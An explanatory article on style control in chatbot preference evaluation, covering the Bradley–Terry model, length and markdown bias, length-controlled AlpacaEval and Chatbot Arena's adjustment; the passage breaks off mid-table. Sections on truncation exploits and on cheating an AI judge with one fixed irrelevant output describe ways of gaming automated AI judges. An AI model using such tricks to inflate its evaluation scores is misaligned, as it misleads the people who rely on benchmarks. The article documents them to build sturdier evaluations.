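# Regression-based style control: separating substance from style in preference judgments and preference training data

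## Pairwise preferences, the Bradley–Terry model and length bias

Regression-based style control is a statistical adjustment for comparisons between chatbot answers. Developers evaluate and train chatbots by showing a judge two answers to the same prompt and recording which one the judge prefers. Judges tend to pick longer answers and those with more headings, bullet points and bold type, so a raw count of wins reflects appearance as well as quality. Style control adds measurements of appearance to the regression that turns votes into scores, then ranks the chatbots by their scores with the estimated effect of appearance removed. Two well-known leaderboards use it. A language model judges the answers on AlpacaEval, and members of the public judge them on Chatbot Arena. Using the same regression to clean up chatbots' training data is newer, and it is less settled whether this works.

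### Preference pairs and judges

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the judge preferred. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena* how their website collects such pairs. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots side by side, and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 chatbots.

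A language model can also act as the judge, reading the prompt and both answers and naming the better one at a fraction of the cost of a human judge. Developers use AI judges for benchmarks and for labelling training data. Developers can use preference labels in three ways, all based on the same equation: to rank the chatbots that wrote the answers, to train a reward model (a network that gives any answer a score), or to train a chatbot directly on the pairs with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

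### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose that chatbot A beats chatbot B with probability p. The odds of a win are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: zero for an even contest, positive when A is the favourite, negative when B is. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every chatbot has a single number, its strength s, and that the log-odds equal the difference between two strengths:

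log( p / (1 − p) ) = s(A) − s(B)

Exponentiating both sides and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp( s(B) − s(A) ))

which is the logistic function of the gap in strength.

The Bradley–Terry model sets the log-odds that one contestant beats another equal to the difference between their strengths. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many justifications for this form, of which I. J. Good's, from 1955, is perhaps the easiest to follow. Good required odds to multiply along a chain, so that if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Logarithms turn these products into sums, and log-odds can add up along every chain only if each is a difference between two numbers, one for each contestant. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess players in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in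 1952, and the Elo ratings still used in chess are closely related to it.

The win rates that Chiang and colleagues report allow a rough check of the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its contests with an older GPT-4, which won 80% of its contests with the small open model Mistral 7B. Multiplying the odds predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mistral 7B 89% of the time, and the recorded figure is 90%. The same calculation through another chatbot, Mistral Medium, predicts 94%, though one of the win rates it uses is based on only 52 votes. The model works well enough as an approximation, and Chiang and colleagues use error bars that remain valid when it is not exactly true.

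Analysts can fit the model with ordinary logistic regression. Each preference pair becomes a row in a table with one column per chatbot, holding +1 for the chatbot that wrote the first answer, −1 for the chatbot that wrote the second, and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Multiplying each entry in a row by that chatbot's strength and adding the results gives s(A) − s(B), so a logistic regression on this table, without an intercept, is the Bradley–Terry model, and its coefficients are the fitted strengths. Adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction, so the analyst has to fix a reference point, usually by setting one chatbot's coefficient to zero. Each coefficient is therefore meaningful only relative to those of the other chatbots in the table.

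Leaderboards often convert log-odds into points on a scale borrowed from chess, where 400 points stand for a tenfold change in the odds. One unit of log-odds is then 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. GPT-4 Turbo's 68% against its predecessor, taken alone, is a gap of 0.75 in log-odds or about 131 points. A few other values:

| Gap in log-odds | Odds | Probability of winning | Elo-style points |
|---|---|---|---|
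| 0.10 | 1.11 to 1 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 to 1 | 56.2% | 43 |
| 0.50 | 1.65 to 1 | 62.2% | 87 |
| 1.00 | 2.72 to 1 | 73.1% | 174 |
| 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 400 |

### The same equation in training

A reward model gives each answer its own score, whereas a ranking gives each chatbot a single strength. A network computes the score, r(x, y), from the prompt x and the answer y. The probability that one answer beats another is again the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Developers train the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible under that formula, which pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. They then have the chatbot write new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The two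 stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) set out the derivation in *BA-DPO*. In the exact solution to the penalized problem, the best chatbot gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r shows that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the chatbot's own probabilities and fit the chatbot directly to the preference pairs.

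The change of unit also changes the model's input. Chatbot Arena's regression estimates a few dozen numbers from hundreds of thousands of votes, and its basic version doesn't use the text of the answers. A reward model takes only text as input, and length and bullet points are among the easiest features to detect in it.

### Home advantage

Statisticians have been adding other explanatory variables, or covariates, to the Bradley–Terry model for half a century. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, traces the practice to a 1973 paper by Springall, who built each contestant's strength out of measured characteristics. Other analysts kept the free strengths and put the characteristics beside them in the same formula. A covariate can also belong to the particular contest, and here Cattelan's example is home advantage in sport, which Alan Agresti had added to a Bradley–Terry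 model of baseball. Let h be +1 when team A plays at home and −1 when team B does:

log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + γh

The regression estimates γ together with the strengths. If γ is 0.2, two equally good teams would each win 55% of their home games against each other. The strengths now describe a game on neutral ground, so a favourable fixture list doesn't raise a team's estimated strength.

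Style control replaces h with a surface difference between the two answers, such as their difference in length or in the number of bold passages. This difference is called a style covariate, and its coefficient γ is called a style coefficient. The model coefficients then describe a contest between answers of equal style. *Skewed Score* (2025), a framework for checking AI judges, adds the difference in length, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), to a model of pairwise verdicts. It estimates a separate length coefficient for each judge around a common average.

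The analogy with home advantage in sport is good but imperfect. A league's schedule determines who plays at home, whereas the length of an answer depends on the chatbot itself, and an answer may be longer because it contains more information.

### How far length and markdown predict the label

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer answer is the chosen one in 56–63% of pairs "across open preference datasets". The range comes from three datasets examined in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The figure is 55.7% for WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% for a Stack Exchange collection labelled by upvotes, and 63.1% for RLCD, whose makers generated the worse answers with prompts such as an instruction to be unhelpful. Only the WebGPT figure comes from people asked to compare two answers, so the support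 is thinner than the broad description suggests. The range corresponds to log-odds of 0.23 to 0.54, or roughly 40 to 93 Elo-style points.

These rates average over all pairs, including those whose answers differ by only a few words. Votes are more lopsided when the difference in length is larger. Ferrara and colleagues analysed 30,847 judgments by 227 people in MultiPref, a dataset that records who cast each vote. An answer with at least one and a half times as many words as its rival won at log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. Answers containing markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type, did just as well, at 0.98. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork reward data. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, that answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time.

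Inattention may explain part of the preference for longer answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public chatbot arena, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. But a high win rate for longer answers does not by itself prove a bias. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was the one built to be better in 99.3% of comparisons, but human judges preferred the output built to be better in only 66.9%, so if anything they picked the longer output too seldom.

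AI judges differ in how much they favour long answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of such judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less. When the annotators called a pair a tie and the AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Not every dataset is badly skewed towards longer answers. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were on average only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate won for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

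### From a small regularity to a large one

A preference for longer answers does limited harm to a ranking. It moves a chatbot up or down in proportion to the length of its answers, and anyone with the vote data can correct for this by refitting the regression with length as a variable. Training, however, optimizes a new chatbot for whatever raises the score, which can include length.

Under the formula behind DPO, a barely noticeable preference in the labels could become a large change in behaviour. Suppose the reward contains a small bonus c for some attribute, such as a bulleted list. Ferrara and colleagues show that the optimal chatbot's odds of giving an answer with the attribute, rather than the same answer without it, grow by a factor of exp(c/β). If c is 0.23, the log-odds behind WebGPT's 55.7%, and β is set to 0.1 for illustration, the odds grow about tenfold.

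Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and their results are less uniform than the formula implies. In the cleanest example, which is artificial, Ferrara and colleagues ended every answer with a signature and simulated annotators who favoured names usually given to women by about 1.0 in log-odds on average. DPO raised the share of such names in a small language model's signatures from half to 96%, an increase of 3.3 in log-odds. On the real votes in MultiPref, DPO lengthened that model's answers by 96 tokens, from 289 to 385, and a larger model's by 68 tokens. Yet it barely changed how often either model used markdown, although the voters had favoured markdown as strongly as length. The strength of a pattern in the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much training will shift a model towards it.

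Reward models show a similar pattern. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on each of their three datasets, the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. It was strongest for WebGPT, the dataset with the least lopsided labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with human votes and +0.36 with a reward model's verdicts. Preference models chose the list-formatted answer in 89.5% of these test pairs, compared with 65.5% in the training sample. This is weaker evidence of amplification than the gap suggests, because people largely agreed with the reward models about lists, and pairs made to differ in format alone should give more one-sided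 results than natural ones.

When a leaderboard fits style covariates alongside its model coefficients, does the adjusted ranking measure the quality of the answers, or only the votes with the effect of one visible habit removed? Does the adjustment also work for training data, where correcting a few coefficients is not enough and a developer must decide whether to keep, reweight or change each pair?

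## How length-controlled AlpacaEval computes a win rate

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that scores a chatbot by how often an AI judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed baseline. Stanford researchers built it in 2023 as a development tool for Alpaca, an early open chatbot, and chose its 805 instructions to resemble what visitors typed into Alpaca's public demo. The chatbot under test answers every instruction, and the judge compares each answer with the baseline's. In AlpacaEval 2.0, released in January 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and acted as the judge.

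According to the developers' documentation on the *alpaca eval* page of PyPI, the public index of Python software, the judge replies with a single token that names the better answer. The software records each verdict as the probability of that token, so a narrow preference might count as 0.6 of a win and a clear one as 0.98. The raw win rate is the average of these 805 probabilities, written as a percentage. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour whichever comes first.

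The developers knew about the preference for longer answers but at first did not correct for it, because the people they had hired as judges shared it. In their comparison of judges, which Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page reproduces, people chose the longer answer in 64% of pairs whose answers differed by more than 30 characters, and an early GPT-4 judge did so in 68%. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of human judges 62.2% of the time, while a single human judge agreed with the majority of the others only 65.7% of the time.

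Chatbot developers could climb the public AlpacaEval leaderboard by making their chatbots' answers longer, so in March 2024 the maintainers switched to a length-controlled win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the win rate a chatbot would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The maintainers compute it with a regression on the judge's existing verdicts, without shortening any answers or asking the judge again.

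### The three terms of the regression

Let m be the chatbot under test, b the baseline and x the instruction. The regression is the Bradley–Terry model with two additions:

log-odds that m wins = [ s(m) − s(b) ] + φ · tanh( d / σ ) + [ k(m) − k(b) ] · D(x)

The first term is the usual difference in strength, with the baseline as the reference point, so s(b) is zero.

In the length term, d is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. Dividing by σ puts the length differences of different chatbots on a common scale. Unlike the usual standardization, the formula does not subtract the average difference, because zero must still mean that the two answers are equally long.

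The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to a straight line near zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1. An answer half a standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.46. At one standard deviation the value is 0.76, and at two it is 0.96. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. If φ is the length coefficient, one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76φ to the log-odds, and no amount of extra length can add more than φ.

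The third term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. D(x) measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, so a high value means that the baseline's opponents tend to do well on it. The multiplier k(m) measures how closely chatbot m follows that pattern. Dubois and colleagues include the term to make the other estimates more precise, since it accounts for variation that would otherwise look like noise. It should also reduce bias in the length coefficient. If a chatbot writes its longest answers on instructions where the baseline is weak, those wins would inflate the length coefficient in a regression without D(x).

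### The order of fitting

The difficulty of an instruction is the same for every chatbot, so Dubois and colleagues estimate it first. They fit one regression to all the chatbots on the leaderboard together, with the multiplier k(m) − k(b) fixed at one, and keep the resulting 805 difficulty values. Then, for each chatbot separately, they estimate only three numbers (strength, length coefficient and multiplier) from its 805 verdicts and the stored difficulties.

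With M chatbots and N instructions, the model has 3M + N parameters, fitted to MN verdicts. For 128 chatbots and 805 instructions, that is 1,189 parameters and 103,040 verdicts. Data are plentiful overall, though each chatbot's own three parameters are estimated from 805 verdicts. To guard against overfitting, Dubois and colleagues penalize large coefficients and use five-fold cross-validation, which checks each fit on data left out of it.

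Fitting the chatbots separately means that adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the others' scores. The drawback is that the difficulty values reflect the chatbots that were on the leaderboard in early 2024. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that refitting the values would give better estimates, but they did not think the improvement justified a leaderboard that kept changing.

Fitting each chatbot separately also gives each one its own length coefficient, whereas the home-advantage model has one coefficient for the whole league. The adjustment can therefore reflect that the judge may reward length more in one chatbot's answers than in another's. The drawback is that each coefficient has to be estimated from a single chatbot's answers, and for some chatbots the difference in length from the baseline may hardly vary.

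Dubois and colleagues added a weak extra penalty on the length coefficient to defend against a particular way of cheating. The penalty makes almost no difference to the scores of ordinary chatbots.

### Deleting the length term

If both answers are equally long, d is zero and the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions that remain:

controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic( s(m) − s(b) + [ k(m) − k(b) ] · D(x) )

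Suppose an invented chatbot has a model term of −0.2, a length coefficient of 0.8 and an instruction term of zero. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The log-odds are then −0.2 + 0.61 = 0.41, and the regression predicts a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the chance is 45%, so the chatbot's predicted advantage comes only from its longer answer.

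The instruction term shifts the result slightly because the averaging comes after the conversion to probabilities. If the term is +1 for half the instructions and −1 for the other half, the controlled chances are 69% and 23%, which average 46%.

The length-controlled win rate is an average of predictions from a logistic regression. The judge's verdicts affect it only through the fitted coefficients, and the verdicts themselves stay unchanged. When a logistic regression has a free intercept and no penalty, its predictions have exactly the same average as its labels. With weak penalties, the predictions that include the length term should therefore average close to the raw win rate, so the gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates is approximately the estimated effect of length.

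Dubois and colleagues wanted the new figure to keep two properties of the old win rate. First, a chatbot compared with itself must score 50%. It does, because the two strengths cancel, the two multipliers cancel, and the two answers have the same length, so the log-odds are zero. The second property is symmetry, which means that if m beats b 45% of the time, b must beat m 55% of the time. Swapping the two chatbots reverses the sign of the model and instruction terms. It also reverses the sign of d, and therefore of the length term, because tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z). The whole sum changes sign, and the probability p becomes 1 − p. Both properties still hold when the length term is deleted.

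Any other term that changes sign when the two answers are swapped would also preserve these properties. For example, analysts could add the difference in the number of lists. Dubois and colleagues suggest extending the method to other biases in this way, and also to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The formula also predicts the result for two chatbots that the judge has never compared. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus had a controlled win rate of 40.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, and the original GPT-4 had 38.1%. If we ignore the instruction term, these win rates correspond to log-odds of −0.39 and −0.49. The difference of 0.10 implies that Claude 3 Opus would win about 52% of comparisons with the original GPT-4 at equal length.

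### What the adjustment did in 2024

As a direct test, Dubois and colleagues ran the same chatbots with three prompts: the standard one, one that asked for as much detail as possible, and one that asked for the shortest answer that still contained everything necessary. A measure of quality should not change much when only the requested length changes.

| Chatbot | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
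|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The raw win rate of GPT-4 Turbo against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the chatbots, the normalized standard deviation over the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. (The PyPI page gives 21% and 6%.)

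The improvement varied by model. On the regression's log-odds scale, the gap between concise and verbose answers shrank by 78% for GPT-4 Turbo and almost vanished for Mixtral. It shrank by only about 42% for Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 GPT-4, by a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and not at all for Alpaca 7B. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its controlled win rate by five points. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* therefore splits the win rate into a part that depends on length and a part that doesn't.

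Proprietary chatbots that wrote short answers gained the most on the leaderboard from length control. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Snorkel's DPO-trained version of Mistral, whose answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Many of the largest falls were among open chatbots trained with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues point out that this would be expected if the chatbots' developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length, intentionally or not.

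The correction depends on more than average length. Guanaco 13B, an older open chatbot, wrote shorter answers than the baseline on average, yet its win rate fell from 3.5% to 3.0% and it dropped 12 places. Half a percentage point can move a chatbot many places at the bottom of the table, where win rates are only a few percent.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

A benchmark can be insensitive to length and still be inaccurate, for example if its scores don't depend on the answers at all. Dubois and colleagues therefore compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. Across the 38 chatbots on both leaderboards, length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

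Length-controlled AlpacaEval had the highest correlation with the Arena of any automatic benchmark that Dubois and colleagues knew of, but the evidence for the improvement is moderate. Their bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the data, gave p-values of 0.07 for the comparison with raw AlpacaEval and 0.06 for the comparison with MT-Bench, another benchmark with an AI judge. Both are above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The chatbots also covered a wide range of ability, which makes high correlations easier to reach. In addition, Dubois and colleagues used the same correlation when comparing possible corrections.

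The Arena's own ranking did not yet correct for length. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the Arena, added that correction that August. So AlpacaEval moved closer to the rankings of voters who themselves liked longer answers. One plausible explanation is that chatbot developers had fitted their answers more closely to AlpacaEval's judge than to human voters, and so gained more from length on AlpacaEval than in the Arena.

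Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, introduce AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how well they perform as judges, without evaluating their own answers. The reasoning is that a model that recognizes good answers also tends to write them. They report that AlignEval matches or surpasses AlpacaEval in reproducing the Arena's ranking. Combined with IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a chatbot has followed instructions, AlignEval reached a correlation of 0.94 over 23 chatbots. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.98 reported in 2024, which comes from a different set of chatbots.

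### Truncated answers and the limits of extrapolation

The regression predicts what would happen at equal length, whether or not the chatbot ever wrote answers of that length. Someone could exploit this by leaving intact the chatbot's answers that are much better than usual and about as long as the baseline's, and cutting the rest down to a few characters. The shortened answers lose, but because they are so short, the regression can attribute their losses to length.

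In a made-up example, the cheat leaves 5% of the answers intact and cuts the rest to fragments. The intact answers win 75% of their comparisons and the fragments all lose, so the raw win rate is 3.75%. Only the intact answers include any as long as the baseline's. A regression with no regularization penalty and no instruction term can fit both groups by giving length a very large coefficient, and it then predicts a win rate of about 75% at equal length.

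When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the effect was smaller but still serious. The doctored answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% and a controlled win rate of 25.9%. The weak penalty on the length coefficient lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The penalty discourages a large coefficient, so the fit attributes poor results to the chatbot's strength first and uses length to explain what is left over.

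Length control is reliable when some of a chatbot's answers are longer than the baseline's and others are shorter, because the regression can then compare the two. When few answers are close to the baseline's length, the result depends on the curve assumed for the effect of length and on the strength of the regularization penalty.

An honest chatbot could run into a milder form of the same problem. If its answers are on average 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 300, then tanh(d/σ) lies between 0.98 and 1 for most of them. The length term is then almost constant, so the regression can barely separate its effect from the chatbot's strength. The penalty on φ tends to push the shared effect into the strength term, where deleting the length term can't remove it. A consistently long-winded chatbot may therefore get a smaller correction than one that is only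 sometimes long-winded. This follows from the formula, but Dubois and colleagues don't report observing it.

Cheating can also exploit the judge itself, and no correction for length will prevent this. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving the same irrelevant output for every instruction.

### Two simpler corrections

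Users of the benchmark had proposed other ways to deal with length, and Dubois and colleagues tested two of them. The length-balanced win rate divides a chatbot's answers into those longer than the baseline's and those shorter, then averages the win rates of the two groups. This requires no regression and no assumption about the shape of the length effect. But if a chatbot writes 785 shorter answers and 20 longer ones, the 20 count for as much as the 785. This makes the estimate unstable and the truncation trick far more rewarding, because a handful of good answers can determine half the score.

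The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and kept a logistic curve, which worked best. The table compares the results. Its last column shows how many points someone can gain by cheating, in this case by truncating GPT-4's weaker answers.

| Measure | Sensitivity to length prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from truncation |
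|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The regression beats the balanced version in every column. Its advantage over normalization is smaller, and normalization is more robust to truncation. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result still behaves like a win rate and can be interpreted as the win rate expected if the outputs were equally long. Dividing by a function of length generally doesn't preserve the properties of a win rate, so the results for m against b and b against m need not add up to 100%. Whether the regression's result can be interpreted causally depends on further assumptions.

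### Use in 2025 and 2026

Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a page in a company's online glossary, dates the public leaderboard's last update to 27 December 2024 and calls the benchmark stale as of October 2026. OpenAI shut off the original judge, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, on 26 March 2026, according to a user's post in the *Deprecation notice* thread on OpenAI's forum. Researchers can still recompute the published scores because the project distributes the baseline's answers and the old verdicts as files, but they can no longer get new verdicts from the same judge through OpenAI's service.

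Researchers who still use the benchmark have to choose another judge, and some had done so before the shutdown. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives length-controlled win rates with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which the developers chose for reliability and to cut judging costs by about 90%. Scores from different judges aren't interchangeable. When Dubois and colleagues tried three judges in 2024, all three ranked five chatbots in the same order, but Mistral Large's win rate was 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as judge, 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and 45.5% when it judged itself.

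AlpacaEval is now used mainly to test new training methods, where researchers compare several versions of one chatbot and don't need an up-to-date leaderboard. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and *SP^2DPO* (2026), which both propose variants of DPO, report both raw and length-controlled win rates. If a method raises only the raw win rate, it has probably just made the answers longer.

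Small differences between controlled win rates still need caution. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had AI judges assess the same answers ten times with settings meant to make their output repeatable. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still reversed its verdicts on AlpacaEval 2 at a rate of 5.3% per verdict. Most of these reversals cancelled out in the averages. But when Ayyagari ranked ten chatbots on each of several benchmarks using that judge, four to six of the nine gaps between adjacent chatbots were not statistically meaningful, mainly because the benchmarks have a limited number of prompts. Length control addresses neither problem; as Ayyagari notes, it changes the average but not the individual verdicts.

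The method is also used outside the benchmark. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the three-term regression to a judge's comparisons of personalized answers. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the controlled and raw win rates agree within one or two points, which is unsurprising because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be.

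The second version of Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from difficult Chatbot Arena prompts, has its own length adjustment. It includes length as a feature in a Bradley–Terry fit, as Chatbot Arena does with its human votes. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with controlled answer length, uses this adjustment to re-score chatbots without changing their answers or the judge's verdicts.

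## How Chatbot Arena adjusts its ranking for length and markdown

Chatbot Arena added its own adjustment in August 2024, five months after AlpacaEval did. Users had been puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience of them suggested. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang offered style as an explanation. When they held length and markdown equal, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and the Claude models rose.

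AlpacaEval fits a separate regression for each chatbot. The Arena fits a single regression to all its votes, with one strength for each chatbot and four style coefficients that every chatbot shares:

log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁·z(length) + γ₂·z(headers) + γ₃·z(bold) + γ₄·z(lists)

The length covariate compares the two answers' token counts, and the other three compare their numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Each z is positive when A's answer has more of the feature and negative when B's has more. To fit a Bradley–Terry model, analysts add the four covariates to the table of votes as columns beside those for the chatbots. The ranking uses only the chatbots' coefficients, so it compares the chatbots as if every z were zero.

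The regression has to estimate the chatbots' strengths and the style coefficients together. If analysts fitted the strengths first, the estimated strength of a chatbot that always writes long answers would already include the benefit of length, leaving little for a later step to correct. In the joint fit, a chatbot's constant habit doesn't show how much voters like length, because the chatbot's own strength could explain the same wins. The length coefficient has to come from how results change when the same chatbots write answers that are longer or shorter than usual relative to their opponents'. The regression then uses that coefficient to adjust for each chatbot's usual answer length.

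### Relative differences

A plain subtraction would treat every 20-token difference alike. Li and colleagues instead divide the difference by the sum of the two lengths:

relative difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens it gives 20/60, or 0.33, about 17 times as much, and a reader would find this difference much easier to notice. The measure depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, so doubling an answer always gives 0.33, whether it grows from 20 tokens to 40 or from 500 to 1,000. The result always lies between −1 and 1. AlpacaEval's tanh curve also limits the effect of very large differences, but it uses the absolute difference, so it treats 520 and 500 tokens the same as 40 and 20.

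The formula works less well for markdown, because many answers have a count of zero. If one answer has no bold passages, the relative difference is 1 whether the other has one or twenty, while eleven against ten gives only 0.05. The covariate therefore mostly indicates whether only one of the answers uses the feature. When neither does, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the software has to handle such pairs separately, most naturally by counting them as equal.

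Li and colleagues then normalize each covariate, which in this kind of regression usually means rescaling it to have a standard deviation of one. Otherwise, the size of a coefficient would depend on how widely its covariate varies, and the coefficients for length and bold type would not be comparable.

### What the coefficients mean

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different sets of style covariates:

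| Covariates in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The published formula puts the style terms directly into the logistic function, so their coefficients are in log-odds per standardized unit. A length coefficient of 0.249 means that one standard deviation of extra relative length multiplies the odds of winning by exp(0.249), or 1.28. With that much extra length, a chatbot would get 56% of the votes against an equally strong one. The effect is about 43 Elo-style points, a third of the 131-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and its predecessor. In the same regression, one standard deviation of extra lists, headers or bold type adds three to five points.

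LMSYS's post does not give the standard deviation of the relative differences, which is needed to convert the coefficient into tokens. If it were 0.3, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would be 1.86 times as long. The 520-token answer would then gain about 3 points from its extra length, and the 40-token answer would gain about 48.

The markdown coefficients shrink sharply when length enters the regression. The coefficient for lists falls by 72%, for bold type by 66% and for headers by 45%. Answers with lists tend also to be long, so when the regression has no column for length, the lists column takes credit for some of the wins that go with length. In ordinary linear regression this borrowed credit follows an exact rule, which holds approximately for logistic regression too:

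list coefficient without length ≈ list coefficient with length + (length coefficient × slope of length on lists)

The slope is the extra length, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation of extra lists when the other columns stay fixed. The published coefficients give 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × slope, so the slope is about 0.32. An answer with many more lists than its opponent is thus usually somewhat longer, and that modest overlap is enough to more than triple the list coefficient, from 0.031 to 0.111. The same calculation gives slopes of 0.15 for bold type and 0.08 for headers.

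Adding markdown controls to a model that already controls for length barely changes the length coefficient, which falls from 0.267 to 0.249. The markdown coefficients are small, so the length coefficient picks up little of their effect when markdown is left out. Li and colleagues conclude that length is the dominant style factor and that markdown effects are "second order". This holds for the average vote, but some chatbots' positions depended heavily on markdown.

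### Which chatbots moved

Chatbots whose scores are too close to separate can share a rank on the Arena. In the plain ranking of August 2024, five chatbots shared sixth place. With style control, their ranks ranged from fourth to eighteenth. The table shows the ranks of these five and four other chatbots under each version of the regression.

| Chatbot | Plain | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
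|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
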